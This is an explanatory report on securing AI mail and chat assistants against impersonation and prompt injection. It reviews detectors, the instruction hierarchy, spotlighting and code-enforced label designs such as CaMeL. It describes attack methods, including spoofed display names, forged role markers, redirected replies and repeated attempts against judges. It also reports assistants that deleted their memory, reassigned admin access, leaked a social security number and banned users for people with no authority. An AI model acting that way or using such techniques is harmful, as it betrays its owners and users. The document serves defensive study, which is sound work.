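Shared accounts and chat services have the same problem with names. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave assistants their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an assistant's owner.

In a channel where the researcher and the assistant had already talked, the assistant detected that the account's permanent user number hadn't changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the assistant had no record of the earlier conversation and treated the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

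Checking the Discord user number could have exposed the impostor in both channels. Users can choose any display name, just as email senders can type any name beside their address, while the user number is closer to an authentication result. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user number in the assistant's standing instructions. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the number before any privileged command runs, because the check wouldn't depend on the model to compare the numbers.

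A researcher emailed two other assistants from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen the owner's accounts. Both refused, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account whether the email was genuine. This check would have been useless if an attacker had controlled that account.

These are individual cases, so they don't provide a success rate. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The cases also can't show that email is safer than chat, because the assistant that accepted the false name used Kimi K2.5 and the two that refused used Claude Opus 4.6.

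### Detectors that read the message

In prompt injection, an attacker's text acts as an instruction to the model. One defense is to scan each message for such text, and most detectors that do this are content classifiers. In LLMail-Inject, participants could write only a subject and body, so the detectors had no evidence about the sender to use.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested commercial-grade text classifiers, a language model acting as a judge, and a detector called TaskTracker. TaskTracker compares a model's internal calculations before and after it reads the email, looking for signs that the email has changed the model's task. Its result still depends on what the attacker wrote, even though it doesn't look for particular words. After the first phase of the contest, the organisers improved their defences and invited new attacks. The table shows recall on emails that had made the assistant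 call its mail-sending tool.

| Detector | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, three versions | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers had trouble because many attacks looked like ordinary work email, which is full of requests. The judge did much better, catching 99.4% of attacks, but someone who kept trying could still get past it. If each working attack independently had a 0.6% chance of escaping the judge, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting at least one through after about 115 attempts.

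The contest results fit this pattern. On the level where attackers also had to extract a profit forecast from another email, 31.8% of the teams that tried to attack GPT-4o-mini eventually beat the judge, compared with 60.0% for a text classifier and 16.6% for all the defences together. Across levels, successful teams failed an average of 506 times against the judge before succeeding, and 89 times against the classifier. There was no penalty for failed attempts, and the organisers told teams which part of each attack had worked. A real attacker would attract attention by sending 506 emails to one person, but could practise on a private copy of the assistant first.

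Evading a detector often weakened the attack. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that the defences detected had got the model to call the tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Fewer than 1% of all submissions completed every step of the attack undetected. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini.

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, used the LLMail-Inject emails to test a cheaper method. Their detector compares the embedding f(x) of an email with the embedding f(x′) of a cleaned version of it:

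drift(x, x′) = 1 − [f(x) · f(x′)] / [‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖]

A large drift means that cleaning changed what the text says, which suggests that the original contained an injection. A statistical procedure divides the drift scores into two groups and sets a threshold between them. On 51,603 pairs of texts, accuracy ranged from 90.75% to 95.55%, depending on the embedding model. The paper reports false positive rates of 1.7% to 5.5%, but the rates calculated from its accuracy and recall figures are about 0.3% to 4.1%.

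A more serious weakness is that a newly arrived email has no cleaned version. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write the cleaned versions in advance. A mail system that could reliably remove injections could give the assistant the cleaned email and wouldn't need to measure drift.

The cleaning wasn't reliable either. In four of the paper's five examples, the "clean" version still contains the attacker's request that the assistant send an email. The detector may therefore have learned to respond to the removal of odd formatting and false claims of authority, even when the harmful request remained. Sekar and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat the detector.

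Dingeto and Leeney report better protection from their own text classifier, AgentRedGuard. Across three models, it reduced the success rate of attacks that had already worked from 85.7–87.9% to 10.4–11.0%. It wrongly flagged none of 110 legitimate texts, but with so few texts the true rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 270 of the 9,900 legitimate messages in the hypothetical inbox.

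This test replayed the same attacks with the classifier in place, so the attacker could not reword them. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, say that the classifier relies on recurring surface features such as fake audit notes and certain styles of domain name. They criticise fixed rules because attackers can reword a message to avoid them, but attackers can evade such a classifier in the same way.

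A message may be able to mislead a model without containing an instruction. Wei and colleagues showed Sonnet three false security alerts on similar web pages. It refused to follow the two that were worded as commands, though it repeated one false value in its warning. It accepted the third, which only stated that two records disagreed, and copied the false information into a report for a vice president. A detector that looks for commands would probably miss the third alert.

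### Telling the model where text came from

The software that runs an assistant can identify whether a piece of text came from the developer, the user or an email. It can pass this information to the model separately from the text itself, by giving each text a role. In a training method called the instruction hierarchy, developers teach the model to prioritize the system prompt, then the user, then the output of tools. Emails arrive through a tool, so the model should follow the user's request over a conflicting command in an email.

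An attacker can try to forge the role by typing the markers that normally open a user's turn. The leading teams in LLMail-Inject often did this, and the organisers removed these markers from emails in the second phase. Mail servers have to remove forged authentication results for the same reason.

Even when a message has the correct role, the model usually, but not always, respects it. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks against newer models, with the emails supplied as tool output. The attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 and 47.0% against GPT-5 mini. These rates are probably high because the replay used attacks that had already worked. Fewer than 7% of the original submissions had made the assistant send the correct message. The researchers also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the old ones. Without refinement, 18% worked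 against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

The instruction hierarchy also classes every email as tool output, so it gives no basis for trusting a verified message from the user's manager more than a stranger's.

Another method, spotlighting, marks the email text itself. In the contest, the software put the emails between random delimiters, replaced the spaces with a random string and told the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Almost no attacks worked against the small model Phi-3 when it had to read many spotlighted emails, probably because it couldn't properly process the strange formatting. If so, it would have been little use as an assistant. GPT-4o-mini remained usable, but 52.9% of teams eventually beat spotlighting on the level where they had to extract the profit forecast.

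### Labels that code enforces

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, keep a record of where data came from and use ordinary code to enforce it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic labels. Data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result keeps the more restrictive labels:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

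public + secret = secret

A summary of one confidential contract and one stranger's email is therefore both secret and untrusted, however harmless its wording.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL uses more detailed labels, which record a value's sources and who may read it. Suppose a Northfield employee tells the assistant to send a contract to the client whose address is in Anna's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

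1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the contract there.
2. An interpreter, which runs the program line by line, fetches the email and labels its contents with their source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address keeps the email's label.
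4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the proposed action and all the labels to a policy. The policy is ordinary code that returns "allow" or "deny".

An attacker who has added text to Anna's email can influence only the address from step 3. The attacker can't add a command to delete files, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. Northfield's policy might allow the contract to go only to addresses that the employee typed or that belong to its permitted readers:

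| Address | Source | Permitted reader | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's | Anna's email | Yes | Allow |
| Attacker's | Anna's email | No | Deny |
| New client's, typed by the employee | Employee | Not listed | Allow |

An attacker cannot change the second decision to "allow" by rewording the email, and would have to find a mistake in the policy, the labels or the interpreter.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which tracks similar labels while the assistant works and hides selected information from the planning model. On AgentDojo, a collection of assistant tasks and injection attacks, FIDES showed "a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected systems. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*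 (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting and two other common defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

AgentDojo isn't a very hard test. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through fewer than 5% of the attacks in benchmarks like it but 32% of those from LLMail-Inject. The test's easiness matters less for CaMeL and FIDES than for a detector, because their protection comes mainly from rules that the attacker's text can't change. It would still be useful to know how often they block legitimate work in a busy inbox.

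The design makes the assistant less useful in some ways. If the employee says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the planning model can't write a complete program without the email's contents. The assistant then has to refuse, ask the employee, or let the email influence the plan. Northfield would also have to keep its lists of permitted readers up to date, or the assistant would refuse to send documents to new clients.

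Labels do little for ranking, because when the employee asks which email is most important, the second model has to work out the answer from untrusted text. CaMeL could prevent the fake payroll email from causing a payment, but the email could still reach the top of the list and persuade the employee directly.

### Fixing the destination of a reply

A much simpler rule can give a mail assistant some of the same protection. Dingeto and Leeney recommend that when the user asks for a reply, the software should address it to the original message's sender and ignore any address in the body. An injected sentence could then no longer redirect the reply.

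The rule needs a precise definition of "sender". Because an attacker can set Reply-To to any address, Northfield's software should use the From address, check that its domain passed DMARC, and ask the user before replying anywhere else. Some legitimate services use a separate reply address, so the user would have to approve those.

Dingeto and Leeney don't report a test of this rule, but their attack categories allow a rough estimate of how many attacks it could stop. In a sample of 96 scenarios chosen to reflect the full collection, 22 attacks changed the destination of an action, 34 changed its content, and 40 put a malicious link into the assistant's answer to the user. The rule could have stopped at most the first 22 (23%), and fewer in practice because some of those involved chat channels and other destinations.

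It also gives no protection when the original sender is the attacker. If the fake payroll email asks for an account number, a reply with the number goes straight to the attacker. The software also has to restrict what the reply can contain, and the reader labels in CaMeL could do this.

Attacks in the same experiments succeeded far less often when the user made a narrow request. When the user said to update only one field of a record, or not to use a particular tool, attacks that tried to exceed those limits succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases on all eight models. The models otherwise varied widely, with attacks succeeding 32% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Users can state a clear limit in a few words, but they can't anticipate every action they should forbid.

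### Authentication is not authority

Even if the software verifies every sender perfectly, it still has to determine what each sender may ask the assistant to do. Northfield's bank can send a customer a genuine request to log in, but this doesn't entitle it to make the customer's assistant log in. A real colleague might ask for a copy of a contract they aren't entitled to read.

The assistants that Shapira and colleagues studied often failed to make this distinction, even when nobody was lying about their identity. Several ran commands for people with no connection to their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful. One refused to give a researcher a social security number when asked for it directly, then revealed it when asked to forward the whole email thread.

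In another case, the same researcher asked two assistants to move a file. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, but one complied and the other refused. The one that refused later warned the other, which agreed to be more careful. Both assistants knew who was asking, but neither had a rule about whether that person could give such an order, so better authentication wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

An authenticated message can also contain someone else's words. If an employee forwards the fake payroll email to a colleague and asks "Is this real?", the forwarded message passes DMARC for northfield.example even though it contains the attacker's instructions. DMARC correctly identifies the domain that sent the message, but not who wrote each sentence, so an assistant that followed every instruction in authenticated emails from colleagues would follow the attacker's too.

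Documents can change after an assistant has accepted them. One researcher persuaded an assistant to help write a set of rules and store a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the page and later added new rules, including a list of people to ban. The assistant followed the list and removed members from the chat server, although the researcher had no right to give those orders.

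A system can keep these questions separate by requiring three conditions before it acts:

act = sender verified AND sender may request this action AND user has authorised it

The mail server can check the first condition, and ordinary code can check the second against a list of permissions. The third depends on what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future defences should consider whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether the proposed action is what the user wanted. A model would still have to interpret unclear requests, so an attacker could try to influence its answer.

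Before a risky action, the software can ask the user directly to confirm it. The confirmation should show the recipient and the data to be sent, taken from the proposed action. If the model wrote the description, an email containing injected instructions could make a transfer to the attacker look like a routine payment. Asking about every small action would defeat the purpose of an assistant, and users who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading.
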